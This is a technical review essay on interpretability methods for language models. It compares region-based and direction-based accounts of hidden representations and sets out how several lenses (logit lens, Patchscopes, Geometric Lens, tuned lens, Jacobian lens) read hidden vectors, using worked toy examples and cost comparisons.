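To find the matrices, Golden runs the model normally but has the software treat the frozen factors as constants when it computes derivatives. The result is called the detached Jacobian, after "detach", the command for this in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The ordinary Jacobian, in which every factor varies, does not reproduce the output. For example, a single Swish unit with input 1 has an output of 0.731. Its frozen factor is also 0.731, so multiplying the input by that factor gives the correct output. The ordinary derivative is 0.928, so multiplying the input by it gives 0.928 instead of 0.731.

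For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the reconstruction had a relative error of about 10^(−6) in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^(−3) in 16-bit arithmetic. The tests covered Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, with a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama as the largest model. In a later paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden repeated the test in 64-bit arithmetic on models with up to 14 billion parameters and found errors below 10^(−13). The errors shrink as precision increases, as expected if rounding is their only source. The equation holds by construction, so the test confirms only that the code froze the right factors.

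The calculation is practical for short texts. Golden reports that it takes about 10 seconds for an eight-token sequence in Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds for the same sequence in Qwen 3 14B at higher precision. For longer texts, an approximate method finds only the strongest directions of each matrix, up to 16 for 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B.

### What the frozen matrices contain

A singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and gives each pair a strength. Golden matched the input directions to the most similar token embeddings and passed the output directions through the unembedding. For the Marin prompt, where Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", the input directions matched "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words with no clear connection to the prompt. The output directions gave possible next words, such as "most" and "first".

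A few directions dominate each matrix. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, which is 1 when only one pair has nonzero strength. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. However, each stable rank describes one matrix for one input. A different prompt has different matrices, whose main directions may differ, so a low stable rank at every input does not confine the model as a whole to a few dimensions.

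The appearance of the predicted word among the output directions is also partly expected, because the matrices must together produce the final vector, which the unembedding turns into the prediction. If each matrix has one dominant output direction, some of those directions must usually resemble that vector. The intermediate layers are more informative. In Qwen 3 14B, the directions in the early layers gave unintelligible words, but by layer 25 they gave words about bridges and roads. The predicted word, "only", became prominent later.

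Golden also tried steering a model with the matrices. He computed one at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt and mixed the result into that layer's output. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Golden calls these pilot results and takes them as evidence that the matrices capture semantic content. But a matrix with a stable rank near 1 sends nearly every input in the same direction or its opposite, so a simpler possible explanation is that it works much like an ordinary steering vector, which a researcher adds to a layer to push the output towards a topic.

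The matrices are not unique either. For the gated unit that outputs xy, at the point (2, 3), freezing x gives the linear function 2y and freezing y gives 3x, and both equal 6 there. Golden freezes the Swish side of SwiGLU. Freezing the other side, together with the sigmoid inside Swish, would be just as exact but would give different matrices, whose singular vectors could decode to different words.

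### Exact at a point or exact in a region

In a ReLU network, the affine map at one input holds throughout the surrounding linear region. The frozen transformer's matrices are exact at the input that produced them but need not hold anywhere else, so Golden calls it "pointwise" linear. The title of the first version includes the phrase "Locally Linear Mappings", which is easy to misread as a claim that the matrices also hold for nearby inputs.

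For an input of 1.1, the Swish unit outputs 0.825. The factor frozen at the input 1 predicts 0.804, while the tangent line at 1, whose slope is the ordinary derivative, predicts 0.824. The frozen factor gives the right output at 1 but the wrong slope, so its error at 1.1 is about fourteen times as large as the tangent's. A researcher therefore needs the ordinary Jacobian to predict how the output responds to a small change.

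Golden argues that nearby inputs matter less in language models, because only a limited set of vectors represents real tokens. This is a fair defence at the input, but hidden vectors in the middle layers vary with the context and can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. When a researcher alters a vector to test a lens, the frozen matrices no longer apply to it.

### Labels without flat regions

A region can be labelled even when the layers are not exactly linear within it. The Geometric Lens runs each hidden vector through the remaining layers with the model's actual activation functions and normalisation, so its readings do not depend on a ReLU approximation or on the choice of segments.

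At each layer, the vectors that share a label form a set, and the model alone determines how these sets divide the space, apart from ties. The trees also still exist, because a vector under static flow keeps its label from layer to layer. In real models, however, the sets do not split into a finite number of flat-sided pieces with one affine map per piece.

This makes it harder to tell how secure a label is. In a ReLU network without normalisation, the activation pattern gives a set of linear inequalities. A researcher can use these and the local affine map to calculate exactly how far a vector can move in a given direction before it leaves its piece or its label changes. Phi-2 and Llama have no such inequalities, so a researcher has to test points along the direction, and even if two points have the same label, points between them could have a different one.

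## Do regions inside the network correspond to concepts?

Ma and Wolfinger interpret a region by following it to an output token. Four years earlier, Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) that regions carry meaning before anyone labels them. They argued that if a network processes a group of neighbouring regions in nearly the same way, the vectors in that group probably represent the same thing. Researchers could then look for a model's concepts by searching for such groups.

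### Why a direction can change its meaning

Interpretability researchers usually work with single neurons or with directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Black and colleagues show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions do better, but a network may represent more features than its vectors have entries, which is called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so a feature that is present makes others look weakly present. A ReLU removes this interference as long as it stays below the unit's threshold, so the nonlinearity is part of how the network keeps its features apart.

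It also makes the effect of moving a hidden vector in a given direction depend on where the vector starts. In a purely linear network, doubling a hidden vector doubles every logit and leaves the prediction unchanged. But when Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's hidden vector for a picture of a cougar, the prediction changed to cheetah. The three-unit network from earlier is a simpler case. For positive x and y, it outputs x + y when the sum is below 1 and 2 − x − y when it is above 1. Adding 0.1 to both inputs therefore raises the output by 0.2 if the sum stays below 1, and lowers it by 0.2 if the sum is already above 1.

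Within a single region this can't happen, because the network acts there as one affine map. Two regions that share a border differ in the state of one unit, so their maps should be similar unless that unit's weights are unusually large. Black and colleagues, who call the regions polytopes, propose that the unit of meaning is a group of nearby regions with similar maps. Regions are nearby if their activation patterns differ in few units. Directions remain useful inside such a group but may not mean the same thing outside it.

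### How the argument fared in experiments

If the argument is right, each small neighbourhood should have one meaning, even where a neuron or direction combines several. Black and colleagues grouped hidden vectors from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 with HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters of points. Most clusters had a single recognisable theme, such as DNA strings or a particular emotional state. Clustering only the activation patterns of GPT-2 small also produced meaningful groups. One early-layer cluster contained "http" and "https", and a later one contained different words for groups of patients in medical trials.

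This is weaker support than it seems. Black and colleagues point out that any fairly smooth function treats nearby vectors alike. Clustering vectors by distance doesn't use region borders. Clustering the patterns does, but a pattern also records roughly where the vector is, since each unit's state shows whether the vector satisfies a linear inequality. Directions also did well in the same model. Black and colleagues extracted 64 of them from one layer of GPT-2 small with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each vector as a sum of non-negative parts. These directions were largely monosemantic, meaning that each had one main meaning.

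The argument also implies that borders should be denser between inputs with different meanings. To measure density, Black and colleagues counted the units that differ between two images' patterns and divided that count by the distance between the images' hidden vectors. In the trained InceptionV1, density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes, but not in an untrained copy. The difference in the trained network was small but statistically significant, and it grew towards the output.

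The last test was to scale a vector up and down. If borders mark the range within which a direction keeps its meaning, the predicted class should change where the scaled vector crosses many of them. Borders were densest about halfway between the original vector and the origin, so they might mark how far a vector can shrink before its meaning changes. But the class often changed when the vector grew, even though borders were sparse there. Black and colleagues call this partial support and say they are not sure the approach is worth its extra complexity.

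### Almost every input has its own region

The complexity comes mostly from the number of regions. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) counted activation patterns in a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, small enough to analyse in full. The model takes sequences of three kinds of brackets and outputs, at each position, the current token, the nesting depth up to 8, and whether the sequence is still valid. On 220,738 samples, the 256 ReLU units in the first MLP produced 67,313 different patterns, and the 256 in the second produced 145,834.

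That is an average of 3.3 samples per pattern in the first MLP and 1.5 in the second. There weren't enough samples for every pattern in the second MLP to occur twice, so at least 70,930 of them, nearly half, occurred exactly once. The task requires far fewer distinctions. Nine meaningful tokens, nine depths and two states of validity allow at most 162 different correct answers, so the second MLP used at least 900 patterns per answer on average.

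We can't check whether the inputs in a region share a meaning if the region contains only one input. Inputs should share a region even less often in larger models. Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, has 4,864 gates in each of its 24 layers. We therefore have to group regions, and any meaning we find depends on how we group them.

Ma and Wolfinger's labels are one such rule, which groups all the regions, or parts of regions, that lead to the same token. Black and colleagues' clusters are another, and they require a sample of data and a clustering algorithm with its own settings. Each vector belongs to at most one cluster, so a text that is both in French and about medicine would need a cluster for that combination, whereas a method based on directions can represent the two features separately. Black and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

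### Stable regions: where the output barely changes

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, grouped vectors by their effect on the output, without fitting anything. They took two prompts, A and B, and recorded the hidden vector at the last position of each after the first layer. They then ran the model on prompt A but replaced that vector with a mixture,

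h_A + α (h_B − h_A)

and raised α from 0 to 1 in 50 evenly spaced values. At each value they measured how far the final hidden vector had moved from its original place. The earlier tokens always came from prompt A, so the results describe one vector in a fixed context.

In Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues followed a line between two prompts, "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Along this line, the final vector hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. The difference between the logits of the two predictions, "quiet" and "a", changed in a similar way. The researchers call the flat stretches stable regions. A typical line between two different prompts crossed one border between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone changed sign. Stable regions thus seem much larger than activation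 regions, though the researchers did not measure their size directly.

They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token fragments from books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper with training. In untrained models, the curve was almost straight. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

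It is less clear that these regions correspond to concepts. For similar prompts, such as two that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight, and Janiak and colleagues conclude that both vectors probably lie in one region. But untrained models, which have no stable regions, also give nearly straight curves. The curves also show distance relative to its final value, so a straight curve doesn't establish that the output changed little. In the larger sample, the pairs with the smoothest curves always had the same last token, and those with the sharpest had different ones. The fragments in one smooth pair ended in "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which share little except their last word. After a single layer, a vector probably still depends heavily on its own token, so these regions may correspond more to words than to concepts.

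### Basins in the middle layers

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues studied hidden vectors in versions of Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 with seven or eight billion parameters. They moved a hidden vector around a circle centred on the origin, which keeps its length constant, and measured how fast the output of the next few layers moved. Where the output moves slowly, the layers bring nearby vectors closer together. They call such a stretch of the circle a basin.

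Two vectors from real text usually lay in separate basins with a fast stretch between them. Finlayson and colleagues made synthetic vectors by shuffling each entry among many real vectors, and pairs of these generally shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each entry's average and spread therefore don't fully explain the basins.

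Some basins match recognisable categories. Finlayson and colleagues averaged hidden vectors over Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek, then examined the plane spanned by the differences between these averages. In layers 16 to 19 of Llama, this plane had three basins, one for each language, with English the largest. In a separate test, they moved vectors from English towards Chinese with no context except the start-of-text token. Vectors produced English tokens in one basin and Chinese tokens in the other. Apart from the start token, this setup is close to static flow, and it links a region's geometry to its labels. The match is coarse, though, because the predicted token could change within a basin while the script stayed the same.

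Llama 3 8B Instruct also had separate basins for refusing and complying with a request. Moving just the first vector of its response into the refusal basin made it refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

The basins also helped with steering. Finlayson and colleagues chose a strength for the steering vector at each token that would take the token to the slowest point of the neighbouring basin, instead of using a fixed strength. The table shows how often the model's top choice was a Chinese or a clearly non-Chinese token. They started from English text, either from Wikipedia, which they also used to find the steering direction, or from other websites.

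| Strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Chosen by basin | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible per token | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The gain over a tuned fixed strength is modest but statistically significant, and larger on text from other websites. This gain is evidence that the basins affect what the model does. However, the comparison includes no other practical rule that adapts the strength to each token, so some of the gain may come from adapting the strength rather than from using the basins to do it. Locating a basin requires no fitting, but the directions here came from averages over texts sorted by language.

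### Regions fitted to the data

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit regions to a large sample of hidden vectors. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, describes the vectors as a collection of overlapping clouds. In row notation, a vector from cloud k is

h = μ_k + z W_k + noise

where μ_k is the centre of the cloud, the rows of W_k are the main directions in which vectors vary around it, and z says how far h lies along each. Training adjusts the centres and directions to make the observed vectors as probable as possible. The model then gives every vector a probability of belonging to each cloud, so the regions have soft borders.

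Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 such models, covering two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clouds and ten directions per cloud. The method requires extensive training, and each fit used 100 million hidden vectors. Llama's vectors have 4,096 entries, so the centres and directions of the largest version come to about 1.4 billion numbers for a single layer.

Some clouds are narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others cover a broad theme, such as films. As the number of clouds increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even at 32,000. Several neighbouring clouds often cover one broader concept, such as emotions. The researcher sets the number of clouds in advance, so a single cloud is not necessarily a natural unit of the model.

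Shafran and colleagues mainly compare the clouds with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild each hidden vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. In their experiments, an average of 75% of the directions active for a vector had no obvious connection to its context. Moving a vector towards a cloud's centre usually steered the model better than using a dictionary direction, typically scoring about twice as high for coherence and fit to the concept. In tests of finding where a model stores a known variable, the clouds beat Desiderata-Based Masking, a strong supervised method, on five of eight tasks and were often competitive with DAS, the best supervised method.

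A fitted cloud describes where hidden vectors lie, but not how the network uses them. Vectors in the same cloud could still lead to different outputs if a sharp border ran between them. The steering and localisation results suggest that many clouds are relevant to the model's behaviour, but a stable region guarantees similar outputs by definition, at least in the context where it was measured.

### The case for directions

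A direction is useful if it means the same thing in different contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure this with the cosine similarity α between two versions of a concept's direction. For gender, one version could be the vector from "queen" to "king" and the other the vector from "woman" to "man". If α is 1, the two are parallel. Suppose a classifier learns the direction in one context and has to separate the two groups in another. Its error is then approximately

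Φ(−α D / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, D is the distance between the two groups' averages in the new context, and σ is the spread of the vectors along the learned direction. If D is four times σ, the error is 2.3% when α is 1 and 15.9% when α is 0.5.

Yang and colleagues prove that applying a ReLU cannot increase a positive α, and generally lowers it, in very wide two-layer networks with a certain symmetry in the data. They therefore tested whether removing a nonlinearity would make directions more consistent in Gemma 4 E2B. They used 18 concepts, each a contrast between two languages represented by 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". They replaced the GELU with the identity function in the MLP just before the hidden vectors they measured, then ran the model again.

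The directions became more consistent for all 18 concepts. Classifiers trained on them generalised at least as well for 17 of the 18, and accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average. In DINOv3, an image model, the same change improved or preserved the consistency of a shape concept in every layer.

This result counts against a strong version of the polytope argument. If concepts depended mainly on the borders that nonlinearities create, removing one nonlinearity should have blurred the concepts. But the test removes the GELU from only one block, and the earlier blocks still shape the vectors. If Gemma 4 has gated units like earlier Gemma models, removing the GELU makes the block quadratic, not linear. The difference between two languages may also be an unusually simple concept. Finlayson and colleagues found language basins along very similar directions, so a concept can have both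 a consistent direction and a region of its own.

### How directions shape the regions

Directions may help determine where the borders of stable regions lie. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated hidden vectors in an early layer and measured how far they could turn before the vectors near the output changed substantially. They took candidate feature directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and compared single directions with mixtures of two.

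Let u and v be the sizes of a perturbation's parts along two directions, and let u_0 and v_0 be the sizes at which each part alone would leave the stable region. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit the border with

(u / u_0)^p + (v / v_0)^p = 1

If p is 2, the border is an ellipse and neither direction is special. If p is greater than 2, the border bulges outwards between the two directions, so the model tolerates a mixture better than a pure feature. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40. Across six models, p was about 2.3 for directions from matched prompts, and close to 2 for random directions and principal components. Directions from a sparse autoencoder gave values above 2, but smaller than those from matched prompts.

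The effect is small. We calculate that with p = 2.4, an even mixture has to be about 6% larger than a pure perturbation to leave the region, if the model is equally sensitive to both directions. But superposition theory predicts a difference of this kind, because a network that stores many overlapping features has to suppress the interference between them while letting real features through. Under this theory, stable regions are partly a product of the feature directions, so a method that looks for only regions or only directions will miss part of the structure.

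## How can a hidden vector be read without training anything?

Whether a concept is a region or a direction, a person can read it only after a method, called a lens, turns the hidden vector into words. Lenses differ mainly in how they handle the layers after the one the vector came from. The logit lens skips those layers, Patchscopes runs them inside another prompt, and the Geometric Lens runs them on the vector alone. None of these three fits any parameters, whereas the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens replace the layers with a matrix estimated from text.

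Let h_k be the vector at one position after k layers, so that h_0 is the embedding and h_L comes out of the last of L layers. All five lenses finish with the same step,

U(h) = norm(h) W_U

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U the unembedding.

A toy model shows how far the readings can diverge. It has one layer left to run and no normalisation. The value-output map of its only attention head sends (x, y) to (0, 0.75x). Its MLP has one unit, which adds ReLU(y − 1) times (0, 2). The two entries of the final vector are the logits of tokens A and B, and the vector to read is (2, 0).

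### Skipping the layers: the logit lens

The logit lens computes U(h_k). The user normalises the hidden vector h_k, multiplies it by the unembedding and sorts the scores. For (2, 0), the answer is A.

Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so h_L equals h_k plus the updates from all later layers. The lens leaves those updates out. Its reading agrees with the model's prediction if the omitted updates are small or favour the token that already leads.

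GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the logit lens applied to an embedding returns roughly the input token itself. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist found that after the first of 48 layers, the distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input. Readers then suggested measuring the KL divergence from the input instead of from the output, and by that measure the change was much smaller. Many input tokens kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

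The user of the lens only has to decide how to treat the final normalisation. The original plots used vectors after layer normalisation but before its learned rescaling. Leaving out the rescaling can change which token scores highest. For example, scale factors of 0.5 and 1 turn the vector (3, 2) into (1.5, 2), which puts the second token ahead of the first. In a 2021 notebook, nostalgebraist also tried a different decoder, which helped a lot with some models.

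The logit lens is known to fail when features drift between layers. The same feature may have a different direction in layer 10 than in the last layer, and the unembedding fits only the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, its output is not interpretable before layer 21.

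One can also change the dictionary instead of the vector. In models that process images, some researchers find the stored text vectors nearest to the hidden vector and read off the words they came from. This needs a collection of text but no training.

### Running the layers inside another prompt: Patchscopes

Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues proposed Patchscopes in 2024. The user chooses a second prompt T, a slot p in that prompt and a layer m. A model, which can be the original one, processes T as usual up to layer m. The hidden vector h_k then replaces the vector in slot p, and the run continues to the end:

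reading = next token the model predicts for T, with h_k in slot p after layer m

Ma and Wolfinger used the default prompt from the official code, "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", where the question mark stands for the hidden vector. Each pair repeats a word or number, which encourages the model to name what is in the slot. Another possible prompt is "The multi-tokens present here are". Ma and Wolfinger note that there is no standard prompt and that nobody has systematically studied the prompt's effect.

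In the toy model, this choice can change the reading. Suppose T has one other token, and the head weights that token 0.8 and the slot 0.2. If the other token's vector is (0, 4), its value is zero. The attention update is then 0.2 × (0, 1.5) = (0, 0.3), the MLP unit stays off, and the final vector is (2, 0.3), which reads as A. If the other token's vector is (4, 0), its value is (0, 3), and the update is 0.8 × (0, 3) + 0.2 × (0, 1.5) = (0, 2.7). The MLP then adds (0, 3.4), and the final vector is (2, 6.1), which reads as B.

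In the second case, most of B's score comes from the prompt. Putting unrelated vectors into the same slot would reveal this, because B would still score highest whatever the slot contained. A real second prompt influences the reading in the same way, through every head of every layer after the patch.

Patchscopes' flexibility is useful because a suitable prompt lets the model continue for several tokens and describe something that has no single-token name. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues place Patchscopes among the most expressive methods, alongside trained systems that answer questions about a vector or describe it in free text. They warn that these methods take more computation and carry a higher risk of confabulation, meaning fluent descriptions with no basis in the vector.

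### Running the layers on the vector alone: the Geometric Lens

The Geometric Lens runs the vector through the model's own remaining layers under static flow, so the transport term is zero in each of them. To read the vector at one position after layer k:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and store h = h_k.
2. For each layer from k + 1 to L, normalise h to get x and add x W_VO to h. Then normalise the new h and add the MLP's output for it.
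3. Compute U(h), including the output bias if the model has one.
4. Report the token with the highest score.

For (2, 0), the static attention update is (0, 1.5). The MLP unit receives 0.5 and adds (0, 1), so the final vector is (2, 2.5) and the reading is B. The logit lens gave A for the same vector.

Position encoding needs almost no special handling here. Rotary embeddings have no effect on a lone token, so the vector gives the same reading whatever position the code assigns to it. GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to the embedding, so h already contains it and adding it again would be a mistake.

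Each layer has to use its own normalisation with its own learned factors, and the final normalisation has to run exactly once. Some software libraries return the last hidden vector with the final normalisation already applied, so normalising it again would apply the learned factors twice.

Layer numbering is another source of error. Ma and Wolfinger define the lens as running from layer ℓ onwards, which is correct if h^(ℓ) is the vector that enters layer ℓ, as in their equation for the residual stream. But they also write h^(L) for the vector that leaves the last layer. Applying the definition literally to that vector would run the last layer twice.

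The easiest implementation runs the model's own code for the remaining layers on a sequence of length one, which avoids most of these traps. It also handles architectures that step 2 does not describe, such as those where attention and MLP run in parallel on the same normalised vector.

### The Geometric Lens is a Patchscope without a prompt

The algorithm above produces the same logits as a Patchscope that uses the same model, a second prompt of one token, and the same layer for reading and patching (m = k). The patch replaces the placeholder token's vector at layer k with h_k, so the choice of placeholder doesn't matter. The remaining layers then process a single token, so the attention update is x W_VO and every later step matches the algorithm.

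The placeholder is at position 1, while h_k may come from position 5 or 500. This difference is harmless with rotary embeddings, for the reason already given. Models that use GPT-2's scheme add position vectors only before the first layer, and the patch overwrites the placeholder's position vector.

The match fails if the tokeniser puts a start token before the placeholder, as those of Llama and Gemma do by default. Every later head then divides its attention weight between the start token and the patched vector. Heads often put much of their weight on a start token, so the reading could change considerably. Finlayson and colleagues used this version, with only the start token as context, when they moved vectors from English towards Chinese.

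Ma and Wolfinger present Patchscopes and the Geometric Lens as separate methods and do not mention the equivalence. If both lenses patch at the layer they read from, an experiment that compares them is comparing two second prompts, one with three examples of repetition and one that is empty. A better result for the Geometric Lens would mean that the empty prompt did better than the default one on that task, and a third prompt might do better than both.

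### What holds by construction

Some properties of the Geometric Lens follow from its definition, and no experiment can contradict them.

After the last layer, no layers remain to run, so the lens returns the model's own prediction. The logit lens does the same if it uses the full final normalisation, and so does a Patchscope that patches after the last layer of the same model. Agreement among these lenses at the end of the network is therefore not evidence that they work.

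When applied to the embedding, the lens runs the entire model on one token and returns the next-token prediction based on that token alone. For "is" in Phi-2, the prediction is " a", whatever words came before. In a model that adds position vectors, the lens treats a token at position 5, for example, as a lone token at that position. The model never receives such an input, because a lone token is always at position 1.

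The first token in a prompt gets the same logits at every layer, because it follows static flow in the real run too. When Ma and Wolfinger plotted the readings for "The" in the prompt about France, all the layers fell on a single point. They describe this as confirming that all of the token's hidden vectors belong to the same cell. The result confirms that the code is correct, but it would also occur in a network with random weights. In a model with a start token, that token has the constant reading instead, and the reading for "The" can vary.

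A later token's reading changes only when attention transport moves its vector into another tree. Logit lens readings can change at every layer, even for a token that never receives context.

The constant reading also reveals a limitation. The MLPs transform the first token's vector in every layer, but the lens returns the finished result each time and shows none of the steps. Something similar should happen with later tokens. If a vector contains "spider" and a request for the number of legs, and the later MLPs can work out "8" from these by themselves, the Geometric Lens should return "8" and not "spider". Critics of the tuned lens complain that it skips ahead to the output. The Geometric Lens also skips ahead, past any computation the remaining layers can do without context.

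It also reads only the next token predicted at the vector's own position. If the vector stores a fact for use at a later token, that fact may not appear in the reading, because the isolated run has no later tokens.

### "Exact", "unique" and "hyperparameter-free"

Ma and Wolfinger say that the lens reads out the exact concept a hidden vector encodes, that it needs no hyperparameters, and that its decoding is unique. They base this on the piecewise-linear regions, whose labels the lens is supposed to reveal.

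The reading algorithm needs only a model that can continue from h_k and produce logits. It does not depend on flat regions, so it would run just as well if every activation function were a sine.

The lens uses the model's actual weights and functions, so it computes the isolated continuation exactly except for rounding, which can decide a near-tie in 16-bit arithmetic. A Patchscope is exact in the same sense, since it returns the model's own prediction for the second prompt. But the isolated continuation may still be the wrong definition of what the vector means.

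Calling the label "unique" is correct if it means that each vector gives one ranking, ties aside. The logit lens also has this property, as does a Patchscope with a fixed prompt. But another reasonable definition can give a different label, because the label can depend on the baseline chosen for the static path. In the toy model, for example, the vector (2, 0) gets label B with a self-weight of 1 and label A with a self-weight of 0.

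The third claim is the strongest, because the formula has nothing to tune and needs no prompt or collected text. Ma and Wolfinger fixed its settings in advance, with the self-weight at 1 and the start token left out. This is an advantage over Patchscopes, where a researcher could try prompts until one gives the expected answer. The advantage doesn't cover every use of the lens, because when Ma and Wolfinger turned the readings into answers for a test, they took them from layer 20, which they had picked after looking at earlier results.

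Ma's case against the Jacobian lens is partly mistaken. Ma left the lens out of the comparison because it depends on a sparsity level and its decomposition is not unique, but both objections apply only to an optional further analysis, which breaks a vector into a small number of word directions. The basic Jacobian lens has no sparsity level and gives one ranking per vector once its matrix is fixed. Ma's other objection, that the matrix depends on the choice of prompts, does apply to the basic lens.

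### Training a map: the tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for drift with an affine map for each layer:

reading = U(h_k A_k + b_k)

According to *Tuned Lens*, the documentation of the accompanying software, the map is necessary because vectors may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer. Training adjusts A_k and b_k to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. Users must supply the training text. Ma and Wolfinger's example is the validation set of the Pile, a large public text collection. After training, a reading takes little more compute than one from the logit lens.

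Belrose and colleagues found that the resulting predictions converge smoothly to the final output, with lower perplexity (less surprise at the actual next token) at each successive layer. Because the training objective rewards this convergence, the result is good evidence that the middle layers contain usable information about the next token, but weaker evidence about what the model does with that information.

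Suppose two entries of a hidden vector always have the same value in the training text, but the later layers use only the first. The tuned lens, a map trained to predict the model's output, can use either entry equally well. If a researcher then changes the second entry, the lens's reading may change while the model's output stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens's objective correlational for this kind of reason. They found the tuned lens less useful than the plain logit lens for studying steps that a model computes but does not print.

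### Averaging derivatives: the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses one matrix per layer but obtains it by measuring effects instead of fitting predictions. The matrix, J_k, is an average of the derivatives of the final vectors with respect to h_k. Gurnee and colleagues average over source positions t, over target positions from t onwards, and over their thousand prompts, which resemble pretraining text. The lens is then

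reading = U(h_k J_k)

The Jacobian lens reduces to the logit lens when J_k is set to the identity matrix. The two give very similar results in the last several layers, but in earlier layers the Jacobian lens produces interpretable words where the logit lens does not.

Averaging over prompts is meant to separate what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say from its effects in particular contexts. For example, a nudge along a "spider" direction might raise the score of "8" by 1 in a prompt about legs and the score of "silk" by 1 in a prompt about webs, while raising the score of "spider", at the current position or a later one, by 0.2 in every prompt. If only one prompt in a thousand is about legs and one is about webs, the average effect is 0.001 for "8" and "silk" but 0.2 for "spider", which therefore ranks first.

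In the toy model, the two Patchscopes contexts are the whole set of prompts, and the attention weights are held fixed. Raising the first entry of the vector by 1 raises A's logit by 1 in both contexts. It raises B's by 0.15 where the MLP unit is off and by 0.45 where it is on, or 0.3 on average. The vector (2, 0) therefore scores 2 for A and 0.6 for B, so the reading is A. B's logit in the second context was 6.1, but nearly all of that came from the other token, and the derivatives exclude that contribution because it doesn't change with the vector.

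The Jacobian lens is closely related to Golden's frozen matrices, which are exact for a single prompt. The lens uses one matrix per layer that works on any prompt, so it loses that exactness. It also applies the derivatives to the whole vector rather than to a small change in it, which is accurate only if the later layers are close to linear over that range.

Estimating the matrices takes a lot of compute, because a straightforward calculation needs one backward pass through the model for every entry of the final vector, which means thousands of passes per prompt. Gurnee and colleagues tried varying the number of prompts, freezing the attention weights, and counting only the current position, and report that these choices did not change their qualitative results.

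The table below compares the lenses on a vector from the middle of Phi-2, after layer 16 of 32. The model's vectors have 2,560 entries and its vocabulary has 51,200, so the unembedding alone takes 131 million multiplications. The Patchscopes count assumes that the slot is the last token of the second prompt, so the other tokens' keys and values are the same for every reading and a program can store them. The count leaves out the small amount of computation needed to attend to those tokens.

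| Lens | Text needed beforehand | Left to the user | Multiplications per reading | Reading of (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | treatment of the final norm | 131 million | A |
| Patchscopes | none | prompt, slot, layer, second model | about 1,390 million | A or B |
| Geometric Lens | none | none, if the start token stays out | about 1,180 million | B |
| Tuned lens | training text | text and training settings | about 138 million | depends on training |
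| Jacobian lens | 1,000 prompts | choice of prompts | about 138 million | A |

Reading one position after every layer with the Geometric Lens means running 32 layers for the first reading, 31 for the second, and so on down to 1, or 528 in total. This is 16.5 times the work of passing one token through the model once. The extra computation is trivial for a model of this size, but it would not be if we monitored every token of a large model.

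### What happens when researchers swap the words

The Jacobian lens also provides a direction for each vocabulary token, the one along which a vector has to move to raise that token's score. Researchers can therefore edit a vector and see whether the model behaves as if the word had changed. For two tokens with directions v_s and v_t, Gurnee and colleagues work out how much of each the vector contains, c_s and c_t, and exchange the two amounts:

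h_new = h + (c_t − c_s) v_s + (c_s − c_t) v_t

If the vector contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", after the swap it contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything outside these two directions stays the same.

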